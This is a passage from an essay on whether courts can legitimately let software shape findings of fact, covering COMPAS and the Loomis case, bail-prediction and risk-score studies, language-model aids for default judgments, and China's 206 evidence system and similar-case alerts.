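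The AI Official with Limited Judicial Powers decides cases alone, but its decision lapses as soon as a party appeals, and a human judge then starts afresh. Buocz prefers this arrangement because the machine's power is visible and anyone can opt out of it. He expects people to accept the machine's decision when the law is clear and to take hard cases to a judge. He therefore concludes that separating judge and machine protects human control better than having them work together.

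The proposal is less convincing for fact-finding. Buocz's official receives the facts as input, so somebody must already have found them. Buocz reserves hard cases for humans because hard legal questions can have several correct answers, so an understandable justification matters more than a higher chance of being right. But whether Ben made a promise has only one correct answer, and a machine that got it right more often would be harder to reject. The right to opt out also protects only those who use it. If Ben loses before the machine and cannot afford an appeal, no person will ever have considered his case.

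### Why a judgment binds

If a neighbour hears Anna and Ben's dispute and decides that Ben owes her money, Ben can ignore him, but if a judge decides the same, the state can take the money from Ben's account. Once the time for an appeal has passed, it can do this even if the judge was wrong. Judgments therefore cannot bind only because they are correct. A common view in legal theory is that they bind because an appointed, independent and answerable person gives them with reasons.

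Buocz argues that a judge gets her democratic legitimacy from being appointed by an elected representative, and that she may not delegate the task of ruling. She may use assistants, human or artificial, as long as she keeps control and can communicate with them. Independence means that nobody with an interest in the result can reward or punish her for it. She is answerable because higher courts can correct her. The reasons she gives let the losing party see why he lost and what he might dispute.

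The people who build court software have none of these qualifications. No representative appointed them to judge Anna's case. Their company may depend on a contract with a ministry that appears in court. No appeal court reviews their choice of model answers, and the company may treat the reasons for that choice as a trade secret.

Better software would do less to protect judicial independence than to meet any other requirement for courts. In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter thinks that engineers can overcome discrimination and that even opaque software can show citizens more about the choices they face, but is more worried about independence. Winter imagines an AI that matches or surpasses humans in everything relevant to judging, so that a country could hand over its courts entirely. Winter argues that people would see such courts as less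 legitimate, and that legislatures would use this to justify ever more specific rules that leave little discretion. Voters would then start to blame the legislature for individual rulings, so even governments that valued independent courts would come under pressure to tighten the rules again. Michaels also expects harm, but because few people would pay attention to the law without judges and lawyers. Winter replies that public attention might move from sensational cases to the rules themselves, which could be an improvement.

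Winter admits that the outcome is uncertain, and the argument concerns law more than facts. Applied to facts, it suggests a return to legal proof, enforced by software. Less advanced systems also put judicial independence at risk. Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence* reports a speech by Dame Victoria Sharp, one of England's most senior judges, about what could happen if the courts came to depend on a small number of AI systems. A company that can raise its prices, withdraw its product or change how it works has power over the courts even if it never takes an interest in a particular case.

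### How a court justified a secret score

In the Wisconsin case of 2016, judges tried to justify using such a tool. It predicted reoffending for use in sentencing and did not help establish what had happened, but the court had to answer many of the same objections.

Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from Northpointe's COMPAS program, which rates three kinds of risk from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk tools. The two sentences totalled six years in prison and five under supervision.

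Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check a secret method, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without dissent but limited how judges may use a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Each report must also carry written warnings, including that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population.

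These limits fit awkwardly with the result. The sentencing judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, which looks very much like the forbidden use. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, concluding that he had essentially given the score "little or no weight". It relied partly on his later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score, a claim nobody can test.

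The same judge had also done some ordinary fact-finding when he decided how much the shooting should count. He compared Loomis's account with the prosecution's and gave Loomis's less weight because it was inconsistent with the facts. Loomis's lawyer could dispute that reasoning, but nobody could give a comparable explanation of the score. The two sides could not even agree whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared Loomis with other men. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused, over her objection, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

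Legal scholars criticised the ruling. Freeman (2016), for example, concluded in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The ruling's arguments are still useful for testing the main defences of a tool that shapes findings.

### Permission from the legislature

If unelected builders lack authority, a legislature could give it to them. Several American states had done something like this by 2016. Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment, and Ohio told its prisons department to select a single validated tool for purposes that included sentencing. Wisconsin's court cited no such law in its own state. The state's corrections department had chosen COMPAS in 2012 for its own officers, and the scores reached judges as an attachment to another report. The courts' formal powers stayed the same throughout.

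A statute would at least have made the change visible and given voters someone to blame. But a law that requires judges to use a tool usually lets whoever builds the tool set the weights. The Carolina of 1532 was more open, because anyone who could read it could learn that a single witness counted as half a proof.

A legislature that wants to close the gap brings back legal proof if it fixes the weights itself, but if it leaves them open, the builders decide. It could avoid some of this difficulty by fixing only the choices that are the same in every case, such as the threshold and who must test the tool, and leaving the weight of Clara's testimony to the judge. Existing laws on AI in courts differ in how far they attempt this.

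### Greater accuracy

A program that convicted fewer innocent people than judges do would be hard to reject just because nobody had appointed it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the point more generally, holding roughly that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by deciding for themselves. On that view, accurate software could make its builders' power legitimate.

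Winter argues that courts may be obliged to use a tool that does better than human judges. Winter's best example is bail, where judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on data about 758,027 people whom the police had arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and tested it on more than 100,000 other cases. In simulations, the program's choices reduced missed court dates and new arrests by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The least favourable estimates were 14.4% and 18.5% respectively, and racial disparities could fall at the same time.

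This is easier to show for bail decisions than for trials, because researchers can check a forecast against whether the released defendant comes back to court. They still have to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done. At trial, no later event shows whether Ben promised, so builders can usually test a fact-finding program only against judges' rulings.

Research on COMPAS was mixed. A New York study reported 71% accuracy, while a 2007 review for California's prisons found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending there. A later California study was more favourable, but rated the forecasts of violence below the usual standard. Another group of researchers found that sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests together predicted as well as the whole program. The Wisconsin judges allowed courts to use the scores, although they wrote that they were in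 no position to evaluate the science.

Even when a gain in accuracy is proven, someone still has to decide how to use it. In the bail study, the choice is between less crime and fewer people in jail. Winter counts it as an advantage that a program sets out these options for citizens, whereas a judge's intuition hides them. That is a good argument for letting a public body make the choice, but it doesn't entitle the software's builders to make it. A public body could set the threshold for conviction in the same way.

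Average accuracy is also weak evidence of independence. If a government controlled a program that decides 100,000 cases a year and made it give the wrong answer in 100 cases involving the government's opponents, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little for most tests to detect. Anyone relying on accuracy would therefore also need to know who can change the program and who would notice a change.

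### The judge's signature

The Wisconsin ruling depends most on the human judge. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that a judge may consider a score, meaning observe it and weigh it with other factors, but may not rely on it, meaning depend on it. If judges follow this rule, the software only informs them and they keep all the judicial power.

The distinction is clear in principle, but only the judge can say which of the two she did, and she may be wrong. Experiments can test whether judges really check what a machine gives them. But even a careful judge can answer only for what she was able to reconsider. Anna's judge can explain why she believed Clara, but not why a message was missing from the summary, and she cannot defend a threshold that nobody told her about.

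The claim that the sentence would have been the same anyway has a further weakness, because courts have no use for scores that never change a sentence. When a score does change one, the people who set the weights have partly determined the sentence, and the judge's signature does not justify their influence. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would give the signature more substance, but a judge cannot do it properly for a tool whose workings are secret.

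Because a judge signs the decision, Anna can still hold one person to account and appeal the decision. The signature justifies the use of judicial power to the extent that the judge had a real opportunity to reach a different finding.

### The chance to contest the tool

Loomis's lawyers relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defence never saw. The US Supreme Court overturned the sentence because the defendant had no opportunity to "deny or explain" it. The Wisconsin judges replied that Loomis had received the same report as the sentencing judge. It included 21 questions and answers about his record, one of which showed that he had been arrested twelve times before. He could correct any wrong answers, and he could argue that other facts made the score misleading.

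He could not dispute how much the twelve arrests counted, which was the part the builders influenced. The same would be true for Anna. Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.857 that Ben promised, and the threshold is 0.9. She can check that it recorded Clara's and David's statements correctly. But the figure assumes an even chance that David is only repeating Clara, and if David heard Ben himself, Anna wins. If she knows about the assumption, she can call David to testify about when he left the dinner.

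Publishing the program would not always reveal such assumptions. A large language model can contain billions of numerical settings, and nobody could tell from them why it accepted Clara's account. Buocz mentions a more practical approach, the counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. A bank might tell someone earning £30,000 that it refused their loan but would have agreed if they earned £45,000. Anna could run the court's program again without Clara's statement, or with the evidence in another order, and show the judge how the answer changed. A University of Cologne blog post on China's smart courts also recommends giving the defence access to the tools. It reports that companies there claim trade secrecy for their algorithms, which undermines procedural justice.

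A right to contest helps some people more than others. An expert to examine the program might charge more than the €3,000 Anna is suing for, while a bank that sues thousands of borrowers could spread the cost across its cases. Anna also has to know that the court used a program. If a party offers a program's output as evidence at trial, the rules on expert evidence apply. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the American test for scientific evidence, but the court did not need to decide this because those rules do not apply at sentencing. The rules also would not normally cover a judge who uses a program in her office to summarise the file, because nobody has offered the summary as evidence.

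The builders of a tool do not give reasons, and the closest substitute is being able to contest the tool. This cannot make the builders independent, but it gives the parties a way to notice when they are not.

### Public acceptance

Courts depend on people obeying their judgments, so it matters whether the public would accept software in them. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked whether public acceptance depends on which part of a judge's work a court automates. They surveyed 269 people in Lithuania in May and June 2021, about half of whom had some experience of court. They divided a judge's work into four stages and asked respondents to choose, on a five-point scale from no automation to full automation, the level they thought most likely to ensure the fairest verdict in most cases at each stage.

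| Stage | What the computer might do | Average level chosen, compared with gathering information |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Find, filter and highlight material | – |
| Analysing information | Interpret material and make predictions | 0.50 points lower |
| Selecting a decision | Rank the possible decisions | 0.56 points lower |
| Implementing the decision | Carry out the decision, for example by writing it up | 0.52 points lower |

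About 40% of respondents chose the middle level of automation for gathering information, compared with 17% to 21% for the other stages, where a low level was the most popular. Lawyers preferred even less automation than others for implementing the decision. The sample was not representative, because the researchers recruited through a legal news site, Facebook groups, emails and personal contacts. The questionnaire's examples of information were legislation, similar cases and legal arguments, and respondents might have been more cautious if asked about a computer that selects the evidence.

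The results are also in tension with Buocz's argument, because people were most comfortable with automation at the AI Librarian stage, where he thinks judges give up power without noticing. They may have good reasons, since a search tool might find material that a biased judge would overlook. But they may also have thought of searching as a neutral task that doesn't affect the decision.

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, studied whether people follow a judge's advice or an AI's. Japan's lay judges sit with professional judges and help decide both guilt and sentence. In two preregistered online experiments, Japanese participants imagined themselves in this role and chose a sentence for a killer on a scale from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). Half read that a judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended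 sentence, and the other half read the reverse. The researchers also varied whether there were mitigating circumstances. In the first experiment, a woman strangled her husband, who either had regularly beaten her or had a chronic illness she was fed up with. In the second, a man killed his mother either because she was terminally ill and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house.

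They expected people to side with the human judge when the circumstances called for understanding. The circumstances had a large effect, but it made no detectable difference who had recommended what:

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Average with mitigating circumstances | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abused wife | 787 of 1,735 | 3.43 | 5.20 |
| Terminally ill mother | 860 of 1,731 | 3.64 | 5.98 |

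Watamura and colleagues suggest that people may give a judge's opinion and an AI's equal weight. But the results fit just as well with participants ignoring both and deciding from the story. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations because no group read the case without recommendations or with two that agreed. The researchers also excluded about half of the participants for failing simple questions about what they had read. The results are evidence against a strong preference for the human judge, which some earlier studies had found. However, participants only chose a sentence and did not have to decide what happened, because the story included the facts.

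Even clear evidence of acceptance would not be enough. People can accept an unfair procedure because they do not know how it works. The Lithuanian respondents rated their knowledge of legal technology at 1.8 out of 5 on average and their trust in it at 4.7 out of 7. A majority can also be comfortable with a tool whose mistakes mostly affect a minority. Loomis had a claim to a fair sentence whatever the people of Wisconsin thought of COMPAS. Acceptance is more persuasive if people know what the builders decided and could have refused it. Buocz thinks this requires a public debate before the change is complete.

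### Clerks, experts and laboratories

Judges have never found facts entirely on their own. A clerk summarises the file, a doctor explains what a bruise means and a laboratory reports that two blood samples match. Judges can seldom repeat this work themselves. Buocz concedes that judges gave up some power to librarians long before anyone used software. It may therefore seem unfair to demand a theory of judicial power for a program when nobody demands one for a clerk.

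Legal systems require an expert witness to be named and qualified, testify openly and answer questions from the other side, which can call its own expert. The paediatrician at Sally Clark's trial showed his multiplication, so statisticians could point out the mistake, although the jury still convicted her. If a program had done the same multiplication to produce a risk score, the jury might have heard only the score, and the mistake could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

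Clerks are a harder comparison, because the parties don't see their memos either and can't question them. But the judge can ask a clerk what he left out, and she learns over time what he tends to miss. A clerk's habits also affect only the cases he works on, and comparison with other courtrooms may expose them, but that comparison isn't available when every judge uses the same program.

Laboratories are the most like software, since they apply one method to thousands of cases and produce results that a judge cannot check by looking at them. A badly calibrated instrument can spoil the evidence in every case it is used for until somebody notices. Courts therefore have reason to ask for testing and records from laboratories and software that they would not ask of a clerk.

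The objection is right that a program should not have to meet a standard that no human helper meets. A program that only prepares a chronology for a judge who reads the whole file needs little more justification than a clerk does. But a program that estimates whether Ben promised is doing the work of an expert. Courts can justify an expert's influence because the law allows the evidence, someone has tested the method, the other side can challenge it, and a judge explains why she believed the evidence. Ben should be able to insist on all of these safeguards before such an estimate counts against him.

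## Does a judge who receives a machine's view remain the decision-maker?

Suppose the court has given Ben every safeguard he asked for. Independent researchers have tested the program, his lawyer has questioned its assumptions, and the judge now reads on her screen that the probability of a promise is 0.92. The law still lets her find for Ben. But she might adopt the figure without weighing the evidence herself. Or she might weigh the evidence and conclude that the figure is wrong, but rule for Anna anyway because disagreeing with the program would get her into trouble. In both cases the judge has only signed the program's finding. American research on risk scores offers the best evidence on whether judges trust machines too much. China's courts show how pressure to agree can build up around a judge who is formally free to disagree.

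### Supervising a machine or dividing the work

Most proposals for AI in court keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must review or approve what the machine produces. Engineers want this because a program may malfunction, someone may tamper with it, or it may work as designed and still do something nobody expected. Lawyers want an appointed judge who can answer for the ruling. Software companies like the arrangement because a judge who approved the output will take some of the blame for it.

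Psychology also helps to explain the appeal of keeping a judge involved. People feel more at ease when a person supervises the machine, and they may even accept more mistakes in exchange for having someone to blame. Supervision also looks like a sensible compromise. Shoppers offered a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive version of a product tend to choose the middle one, and an assisted judge seems to be a similar middle option between a slow, unaided judge and the alarming prospect of a court without judges.

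The compromise works only if the judge and the program correct each other's mistakes, and some legal scholars argue that this often won't happen. People expect a machine to fail in the ways a person would, so they overlook other kinds of failure. They also have the most trouble spotting errors in tasks they are bad at, which are the tasks they most want help with. A judge who cannot keep 40 exhibits in mind will welcome a program that combines them, but she will have trouble noticing that it has counted Clara's story twice.

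Supervising a machine is also dull. People's attention to rare events fades with time, and it fades faster the better the machine seems. After 300 accurate chronologies, a judge has little reason to suspect the next one. She may also lose the skill to catch a mistake because she no longer prepares chronologies herself. Research on fading skills mostly concerns pilots, drivers and clinicians, so applying it to judges is a plausible inference.

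The critics' most serious worry is that the judge's presence makes courts less careful about the tools they adopt. A court might install a tool that it would never allow to decide cases alone, because it expects a judge to check the output. If she doesn't, the parties are worse off than under an openly automated system, which the court would have tested more strictly.

These scholars would give software and the judge separate tasks. Software could transcribe the hearing, organise the documents and anonymise the judgment, and the judge would find the facts without its help. Transcription suits this plan because everyone in the courtroom can read the text as it appears and object to a mistake. Buocz similarly proposes letting a machine decide alone until somebody appeals, but he would divide up the cases rather than the tasks within them.

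The judge's work is easy to separate from the program's when the program only produces a transcript, but difficult when it deals with evidence. A summary of Clara's testimony adds nothing to it, but the program determines what is left out. A forecast or a lie detector adds information that was not in the file. If the judge asks the program whether Ben promised, or has it draft the judgment, nobody can afterwards separate her contribution from the program's. For such cases Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, would move the duty of oversight from the individual to the institution. The court would have to publish a written justification for the tool, including evidence that human supervision of it works, and could not use the tool without that evidence.

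In the European Union, courts may ask the judges who use a high-risk AI system to oversee it as well. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, concludes that this is too big a task for those judges alone.

A strict division would deprive judges of useful help with fact-finding. It would rule out Judge Rodriguez's timelines and his imagined search for discriminatory remarks, even if he checked every line. Whether courts should accept that loss depends on how judges respond to advice in practice.

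### Two ways to misuse advice

A judge can accept wrong advice, which is called automation bias, or reject correct advice. Suppose 100 cases each depend on one yes-or-no question of fact, and the program answers 90 of them correctly. Working alone, the judge would answer 80 correctly, and she is as likely to be right where the program is wrong as where it is right. She would therefore be right in 72 of the 90 cases the program gets right and in 8 of the 10 it gets wrong.

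| How the judge uses the program | Correct findings | Mistakes she would have avoided alone | Correct advice she rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80 | 0 | 18 |
| Always follows it | 90 | 8 | 0 |
| Follows it unless she would have caught its mistake | 98 | 0 | 0 |

When a program is more accurate than a judge, she would make fewer factual errors by always following it, but she would no longer be the decision-maker. Higher average accuracy therefore does not show that the judge is still deciding. Researchers have to look separately at the cases the program got wrong, and an accurate program produces few of them. People who lost because the judge deferred to the program also have a complaint that the average hides, because their cases would have been decided correctly without it.

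### How judges responded to risk scores

Bail and sentencing are the easiest places to study these mistakes, because a forecast about a released defendant can later be checked against what happened. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on risk tools and concluded that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions. They found no evidence that judges rely on the tools too heavily.

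The strongest study is a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by Kosuke Imai and colleagues. It covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score built from nine factors about the defendant. Whether the judge saw the score was decided at random, so the cases with and without it should have been otherwise alike. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. But there was no significant difference between the two groups in how often judges were too lenient with people who went on to reoffend, or too strict with people who did not. The result was the same across gender and race.

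The 70% figure does not by itself show that the score influenced judges, because a judge who never opened the report would also count as following it whenever it recommended what she already had in mind. To measure the score's influence, researchers have to compare the decisions of judges who saw it with those of judges who did not, and here that comparison showed little difference.

A null result can also mean that a trial was too small. The main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of cases. If about half the defendants had a score, the margin of error for a difference between the groups is roughly four percentage points. The trial would probably have detected a large effect, but it could have missed an effect of two or three points.

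Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. Judges often declined its recommendations to divert people from prison. The tool's influence also shrank over time, whereas growing automation bias should have increased it. Judges' departures from the advice tended towards leniency in ways connected with the offender's age, marriage and employment, while Black offenders received longer sentences than the advice implied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this last pattern as a hint of bias against an out-group, though it could also reflect facts about the cases that were missing from the data.

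Laboratory experiments, mostly with members of the public, also suggest that people often keep their own judgment after seeing an algorithm's advice. In one, participants changed their forecast in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, people with advice predicted better than people without it but much worse than the algorithm, so they must have rejected a good deal of correct advice.

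One set of results shows a larger effect than the review's wording implies. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration with a risk tool were 0.63 times the odds without one. If 50 out of 100 people would be incarcerated without a tool, the ratio implies about 39 with one. The reason to discount the figure is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Places that adopt a risk tool may also be trying to reduce their jail population in other ways.

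### Were the judges wrong to refuse?

In these studies, judges rejected advice much more often than they accepted it uncritically. Rejecting advice is a failure only if the advice was good. Researchers often grade a risk tool by how often it gives a higher score to a person who went on to reoffend or miss court than to a person who did not. Guessing would achieve 50%. A systematic review of six pretrial tools found values between 64% and 73%, so a judge has plenty of legitimate reasons to disagree with such a tool.

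Judges in Dane County were probably wise, on the whole, to refuse the score's recommendations. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the trial to compare those recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen the score. The score classified more people wrongly than the judges did, and following it would have meant cash bail for more people who did not need it.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail in New York, judges released defendants whose predicted risk was 75% at nearly the same rate as defendants whose risk was 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people arrested for minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. A program trained only to copy the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it learned their usual reasoning without the distractions of a particular day.

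Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others did worse. Cases reached the judges at random, so differences in results reflected the judges and not the defendants. To find out why some judges did better, the researchers collected details from the case reports that they had not given the algorithm, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the view of a pretrial officer. These details helped to predict the decisions of the better judges but not those of the weaker ones. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating features or who faced a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker ones tended to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict misconduct.

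That explanation is tentative, since there were only 62 judges. It is still the closest these studies come to showing human judgement working as its defenders describe. The better judges had noticed something true about the person that the program did not have, though the weaker judges presumably thought they had noticed something too.

Two things limit how far this evidence should reassure Ben. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to recommendations as she sees them in a larger share of her cases. If real judges behave like this, a trial that shows scores for only some defendants will underestimate the effect of a system that covers every case. The second limit is that the evidence concerns risk scores, which a judge can ignore and still read the file as she always has, whereas a summary or a draft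 replaces some of that reading.

### Recommendations and drafts from language models

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested advice of this newer kind. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant does not answer the claim. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. The claimants in the study were companies that buy old debts from banks, and the court still has to check that their papers prove the debt. For example, it must establish who owns the debt, how much the defendant owed, and whether the last payment was recent enough for the company to sue. These are findings of fact, although they are based on documents rather than witnesses.

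The court's attorneys have about four minutes to verify more than a dozen requirements in each case, which averages 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% the court should have refused it, in 10% it should have awarded less, and in 32% the creditor should first have corrected its papers. People made these decisions without a machine to defer to, but they had so little time that in effect they deferred to the creditor.

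For each requirement, the researchers' assistant gives a recommendation on whether the evidence meets it and quotes the passages it relied on, which the user can open in the original document. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant worked faster and were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. The gains were largest, with up to 62% fewer errors, when the answer was deep in the documents.

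This is good evidence that software can help people find facts in a long file. But as the table of 100 cases shows, averages like these could come from students who checked every quotation or from students who just clicked "agree". The answers were also easier to settle than most. Three trained students marked each case using guidelines that lawyers had written with the court, and the majority view counted as correct. Before the vote, the three agreed on 88% to 100% of answers, depending on the requirement. Three careful readers would probably agree less often about what "sort it out by summer" meant.

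Worledge and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with lawyers' tasks. In one, 59 law students wrote legal documents with or without GPT-4, which made them much faster but had little or no effect on the quality of their work. In another, 206 law students worked on legal complaints with an AI summary or with AI highlighting of the original text. Highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. These experiments measured the quality and speed of the work, not whether the AI had changed the students' minds. The participants were also all students, whereas a judge brings more experience to a draft and often has less time.

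Judges will probably defer more to a draft judgment than to a score. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's wrong recommendations, and a draft judgment is a long explanation of this kind. They also cite evidence that the reasons a language model gives may not match what led to its answer. A judge may therefore be persuaded by a paragraph on Clara's honesty when the model's conclusion actually depended on the order of the exhibits. Quotations that the judge can check against the file are a partial remedy.

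Judges have also long been receptive to advice from people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research from 1975 on judges who said they weighed many factors in setting bail, such as the criminal record and local ties, but relied almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended. In a later experiment, a rule using only two factors best described how three-quarters of the participants decided. Many other studies have found that judges are prone to anchoring, in which the first number they hear pulls their own estimate towards it. A draft resembles the prosecutor's recommendation more than it resembles a risk score, because it proposes a complete result and the grounds for it. The comparison is only suggestive, but it makes the reassuring research on risk scores a poor guide to drafting tools.

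### The 206 system in Shanghai

China has the largest deployment of software that comments on a judge's findings. Its best-known system, called 206, deals with evidence. Shanghai's High People's Court developed it with iFlytek, a speech and language technology company that assigned more than 300 technicians to the project. The system first covered criminal cases and later some civil and commercial ones.

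The program's designers turned the rules on evidence into checklists for each type of offence. The program reviews individual items of evidence, then checks whether together they form a chain that meets the legal standard of proof. It also checks a suspect's statements for contradictions. During a trial, the judge, the prosecutor and the defendant all have screens. The program uses voice recognition to follow what people say, shows the relevant statement or video as it comes up, and afterwards gives an assessment of whether the chain is complete.

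Police and prosecutors have their own versions. The prosecutors' version contains minimum requirements for arrest and prosecution in 71 types of offence. An official who arrests somebody against the program's advice may have to justify the arrest or face an inquiry later. The branches have shared one system since December 2018, so a criminal case in Shanghai can be handled online from the first police entry to parole.

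Much of what the program does protects suspects. If it points out before trial that a file lacks a laboratory report or that the police obtained a statement improperly, a weak case may never reach a judge. Damaška would recognise this as a blocking rule, since the missing item prevents a conviction and nothing obliges anyone to convict. The problem arises when the program reports that the standard has been met. The judge still makes the final decision, but to acquit she has to contradict a result that everyone in the room has seen.

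Such a report is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the police use the same checklist to build the file. If they keep working until the file passes, files against innocent suspects may pass nearly as often as files against guilty ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then close to 1, so a pass should hardly change the judge's belief that the suspect is guilty. A complete file can also contain a false confession, or a witness who only repeats another, and the checklist gives the judge a reason to think she needn't ask about either.

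### Alerts and multiple-choice judgments

Other Chinese systems compare the judge's draft with other judges' decisions. In 2017 the Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases from their own court, decided or pending, and to write a report on them using the official platforms. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, a short account based on fieldwork and official documents, describes the systems that have developed around this duty. Some warn the judge when a draft departs from earlier rulings or internal guidelines, and some propose a correction. The judge must then justify the departure to the court's leadership before she can go on. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Often the court's management, rather than the law, defines which cases count as similar.

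Luo describes drafting platforms, still experimental but spreading quickly, that use set templates to write the whole judgment, from the facts to the verdict. Judges at a court in Jiangsu province called theirs "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to add their own view. Luo does not count how often judges reject an option or an alert, so the account is better evidence of how the pressure works than of how strong it is.

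A judge's position in the court system adds to the pressure. Chinese judges receive a yearly score that affects their careers and depends mainly on how many cases they finish, adjusted for difficulty. An alert can affect that score indirectly, because defending a departure takes time the judge could have spent finishing other cases. She also has to defend it to people who have influence over her future.

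Suppose the alert favours Anna and the judge thinks there is a probability *p* that Ben should win. A wrong judgment counts as a loss of 1, and the trouble of departing from the alert counts as a loss of *c*. The judge's expected loss is *p* if she follows the alert and (1 − *p*) + *c* if she departs from it, so departing is better for her only when *p* is greater than (1 + *c*)/2.

If departing from the software's view is no trouble to the judge, the threshold is 50%, as the civil standard requires. If it troubles her 0.4 times as much as a wrong judgment would (*c* = 0.4), the threshold rises to 70%. A judge who is 65% sure that Ben should win would then rule for Anna. If *c* reaches 1, she never departs. The numbers are invented, but any such trouble raises the threshold, and only for rulings against the software's view. Her decision space has become smaller, although the law and her powers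 are unchanged.

This problem differs from automation bias because the judge in the example has weighed the evidence and seen that the alert is probably wrong. Training her to be more sceptical of machines would not help, because she already is. Experiments with law students would not detect the problem, because a student who disagrees with the software does not have to explain herself to anyone who controls her promotion.

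Alerts may also distort how judges find the facts. A program identifies similar cases from the judge's description of the facts. A judge who wants to rule for Ben without an argument could describe his message as a vague remark between friends, so that the case resembles earlier ones in which the claimant lost. If she wants to save time, she could write that he "acknowledged the debt", which fits the cases that claimants won. Either way, she would be choosing her description to suit the result, which should instead depend on the facts. Luo reports something similar in legal reasoning, where judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it.

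### Consistency, and who is watching

Chinese courts make a serious argument for these systems, that similar people should receive similar judgments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases in which outcomes varied enormously from judge to judge, even though cases were assigned at random. Other research suggests that a judge who has just granted several requests becomes more likely to refuse the next one, as if the results should balance out. Someone who lost for that reason would have wanted the system to alert the judge.

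The argument is strongest for routine disputes. In Sichuan province, judges, law professors and programmers built a system for road accidents. It takes facts such as the weather, the traffic lights and the drivers' details from police records, compares them with tens of thousands of earlier decisions, and suggests a settlement. Most drivers who collide at a junction would rather have the usual answer quickly than an original one. The Supreme People's Court justifies automating easy cases by claiming that they make up more than 70% of the total and that judges will have more time for the difficult ones.

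Chinese judges were not independent before the software either. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes how junior judges have long passed difficult cases up to a presiding judge, who might take them to a meeting of the division and from there to the court's adjudication committee. Under Hu Jintao, officials often pressed courts to change decisions to calm the public, and Papagianneas reports that reforms under Xi Jinping have made this less common. A recorded warning may be better for Anna than an unrecorded telephone call. A judge accused of favouring one side can also point to the similar-case report in her defence.

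Papagianneas argues, however, that the software also serves political supervision, by letting court leaders more systematically find the cases in which they want to intervene while ordinary cases still follow the rules. His main evidence is a set of official reports on model projects, written by court officials for other officials. These reports are a good guide to what courts want from the technology, but they don't reliably show whether judges follow its suggestions.

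The claim of fairness also applies to fewer questions than the claim of consistency. Earlier judgments are a reasonable guide to how much compensation a broken leg deserves, because people with the same injury should receive similar amounts. They are a much worse guide to whether Ben made a promise, because, as with Cohen's rodeo, the pattern among other people would be the same whether or not he had. With an alert, the judge also has to justify treating the man in front of her as an individual.

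Appeals would normally reveal whether the alerts are producing wrong findings. Luo thinks appeals are losing that function, because a decision that matches the software's suggestion reaches the higher court with the software's authority behind it, and that court may well consult similar software. A province could test the alerts more reliably by switching them off for a random selection of judges, then having experienced judges from elsewhere rehear the evidence in a sample of cases without knowing which ones had come with an alert. If the alerts improve fact-finding, the panel should agree more often with the judges who had them, including in cases where the alert and the judge's first draft disagreed.

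## What do courts and laws now allow judges to delegate?

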